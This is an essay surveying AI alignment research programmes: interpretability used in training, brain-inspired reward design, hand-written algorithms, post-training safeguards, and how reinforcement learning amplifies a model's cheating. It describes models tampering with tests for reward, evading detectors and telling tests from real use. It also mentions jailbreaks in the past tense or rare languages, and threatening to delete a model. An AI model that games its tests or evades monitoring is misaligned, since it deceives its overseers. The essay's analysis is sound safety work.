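Using interpretability in training could also make it less reliable as a test. Suppose a company has 100 models, 10 of which have an unintended goal, and a detector that flags 8 of those 10 and never raises a false alarm. If the company rejects the flagged models, it keeps 92, of which 2 have the goal. If it instead trains the flagged models until the detector no longer flags them, half might lose the goal while the other half keep it in a form the detector misses. The company would then keep all 100 models, of which 6 have the goal, and the detector would flag none of them.

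Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this training defeat the detector, but reports a method that worked for hallucinations (claims a model makes up). A probe, a small detector trained on activations, scores the model's answers and supplies the reward. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't evade it by changing its own representations. Goodfire says this reduced hallucinations and kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It also says the probe could still detect hallucinations when applied to the trained model itself, which surprised its researchers.

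This is a company's account of its own work. The model could also, in principle, learn to word false claims so that the frozen copy doesn't represent them as false. Researchers can look for this by checking claims against the facts, but they have no similar way to check whether a model has an unintended goal.

Goodfire also suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training tools have to run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final test happens once, so it can use AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. But Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so a model that learned to get past one might get past the others.

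### A teacher inside the brain

Byrnes expects that powerful AI will work more like a brain than like today's language models. People would write its learning algorithm, planning procedure and reward function, so they could understand all three. The world-model it learns, which holds its knowledge, would be mostly opaque, for much the same reason that Lillicrap and Kording gave in their balloon example. Byrnes therefore concentrates on the reward function, which shapes the goals the system develops.

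Adam Marblestone, who wrote with Wayne and Kording about the brain's many objectives, explains this approach in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. It is therefore puzzling that people feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, since evolution can't have built in a circuit that recognises scientists.

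Byrnes's answer is that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. He uses laughter as an example:

1. An innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when somebody tickles a baby.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laughter.
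3. The connections that help it predict survive, and the others weaken.
4. Later, a joke activates some of the same learned patterns, and the person laughs, although the innate circuit has no representation of jokes.

If people's kindness develops in a similar way, then evolution has produced a way to attach a simple reward to a complicated concept without reading the world-model that contains it. That is the best argument for Byrnes's programme, since AI developers have the same problem. A 2023 study of mice provides some indirect evidence for his division of the brain. It found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places most of the innate complexity. But nobody has worked out the details of the Thought Assessors, and Marblestone thinks testing them would take large brain-mapping projects and several years.

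He also says that if large language models turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence, we can learn little about AI safety from this picture of the brain. Even a perfect account of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an AI far more capable than a person. A Thought Assessor does much the same job as a probe, so a system that plans to increase its reward might learn to trigger the Assessor in ways the designers didn't intend. Byrnes considers the main problem unsolved. Something in the world-model may acquire a positive value that it shouldn't have, and the system will also have to judge plans unlike any it has seen before.

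### Five million lines of Python

Mayer argues that nobody can reason coherently about a system without a good idea of how it works inside. He therefore wants to find the algorithms that build a world-model and write them by hand, instead of letting gradient descent find them. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the world-model would change, which should make the system easier to reason about. He would then give the system one narrow but decisive task, such as uploading a human mind to a computer.

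Mayer points to the network that learned to add numbers and take the remainder by using trigonometry. A programmer would write something much simpler. Byrnes replies that this example is a poor guide to harder tasks, because the programmer's version contains nothing that needs a label, unlike a program for recognising images. For that task, he compares a network with 100 million weights to a program with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. He thinks the program would be somewhat easier to understand, but not by enough to matter.

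Mayer thinks that knowing how a system stores its concepts would let designers restrict them. For example, they could limit a system to the concepts its task requires, so that it couldn't think about manipulating people. Byrnes doubts this would work, because a system looking for the best way to develop a better solar cell would find that it helps to persuade people to provide money and equipment. He also argues that the difference between advising and manipulating somebody has very little to do with how a system stores its knowledge.

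His more serious objection is about timing. He agrees that understanding intelligence would be very useful for alignment research, but so would having the source code of a dangerous superintelligence, and publishing that would be a disaster. If Mayer succeeded, AI might also need much less computing power, so many more people could build it. Mayer agrees that he would have to keep a working algorithm secret, and says ideally nobody would even run it.

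*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* applies the same worry to interpretability. The essay argues that people can't align an AI smarter than themselves without a science of how such minds work. But it also argues that trained networks are probably full of inefficient hacks, and that researchers who find them will learn how to make AI more capable before they learn how to direct it. One reader replied that the Wright brothers solved the problem of control only after they had built a glider good enough to practise on. That is a fair point about gliders, but a glider crash harms only the people nearby, while an AI that no one can direct could harm many more.

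Byrnes's case seems stronger than Mayer's. To show that hand-written algorithms would help with alignment, Mayer would need an example of a safety property that follows from the structure of a world-model, and he hasn't yet proposed a convincing one. Byrnes points out that Mayer could look for one safely by assuming an existing format, such as a network of probabilities.

### Steam engines and safeguards

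Biderman and colleagues reject the common view that AI needs no deeper theory as long as experiments, benchmarks and later fixes keep improving it. They also describe a more modest view, which they call safety pragmatism. On this view, companies won't wait for researchers to understand their models, so researchers should reduce harm now with methods applied after training. Critics associate such views with the people who trained language models to be helpful assistants, though someone can develop these methods without thinking they will always be enough.

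Safeguards have an advantage over every kind of explanation because developers can use them without finding out why a model would produce a harmful output. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions works equally well whether the model would have given them out of malice, confusion or eagerness to please.

Biderman and colleagues reply that these fixes are fragile. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and users can get around it by asking for something dangerous in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Barez and colleagues add that tests don't explain the failures they find. If a tester gets past a safeguard by threatening to delete the model, the developer learns that this threat works, but not why it works or what else will.

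Biderman and colleagues say that many recurring failures result directly from fixing problems after training. That is hard to establish because nobody has a capable model designed from a good theory of training to compare with. Their best example is filtering papers on risky biology out of pretraining data, but filtering removes knowledge, and there is no list of documents whose deletion would remove a goal.

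These researchers want developers to keep safeguards while the science develops, and they accept that waiting for it may be impractical. They don't oppose post-training, which is itself a form of training. Barez and colleagues point out that flattery and cheating for reward arise mostly at that stage. So they disagree with the pragmatists mainly about how to divide money and researchers between developing the next fix and studying the cause of the problem.

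Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI to the steam engine. Engineers first built engines by trial and error. As they raised the pressure and temperature, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Engines were useful before the theory existed, though, and the push for theory came after people had died. Whether the same order would be acceptable for AI depends on how bad the first accidents are.

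### When the model produces its own data

Most plans for controlling a model through its data assume that the developer can inspect the data before training. In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist until the model acts. Suppose a model fixes software bugs and gets a reward of 1 whenever its code passes the tests. At first it makes an honest attempt 99 per cent of the time, and half of those attempts succeed. The other 1 per cent of the time it tampers with the tests, which always works. If each round of training multiplies each method's probability by its average reward, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, the odds of cheating double every round.

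| Starting rate of cheating | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models have the same tasks and reward, but small differences in what they tried at the start, which could come from the random seed, lead to very different training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that any theory of how data shape a model will have to cover this loop. The patterning experiments don't cover it, because Wang and Murfet changed the data once, before training began. They plan a version that adjusts the data continuously.

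Goodfire argues that reinforcement learning strengthens the case for monitoring what a model learns at each step, since nobody can anticipate every interaction between a model and its environment. Monitoring would have to start early. The first model cheats only 2 per cent of the time after one round, and correcting it then would probably be easier than after seven rounds.

### One decision about release

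Suppose a developer has trained a language model in this way and must decide whether to release it. The developer wonders whether the model's goal is now to get high scores instead of doing what users want.

| Approach | Access it needs | When it helps | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic reading | Weights and activations | Between training and release | Signs of a goal that somebody thought to look for |
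| Complete understanding | Weights, and methods nobody has yet | Between training and release | That the model has no such goal |
| Science of training | Data, checkpoints and training logs | Before and during training | How likely this training was to produce the goal, and when signs of it appeared |
| Byrnes's programme | Reward function and learning algorithm | Before anyone builds the system | What the reward encourages |
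| Mayer's programme | A different kind of system | Before anyone builds the system | Nothing about this model |
| Tests and safeguards | The ability to question the model and control its use | Before and after release | That it behaved well in the tests, and that some harmful outputs won't reach users |

A developer would most like to know that a model has no hidden objective, and only a complete understanding of the model could establish that. Barez and colleagues report that models trained to disclose hidden objectives can do so accurately, but they warn that a model's own account can't show that it has none.

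Tests also give limited evidence of how a model would behave with real power, and better questions may not fix this. *AI as a science* compares testing to making Bob the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is a poor guide to what he would do with an army. Researchers try to get round this by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, but that works only if they have found everything the model uses to tell a test from real use.

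So the developer can only make the goal less likely. Of the 92 models that passed the detector, 2 had the unintended goal. A second check that also catches 80 per cent of such models would leave 0.4 on average, provided that it works as well on models that the first one missed. This is a good reason to combine evidence from activations, training logs and behaviour, which are less likely to miss the same models than three sets of test questions are.

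The amount of evidence needed also depends on how the model is released. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep monitoring it, add filters and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filters, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model.
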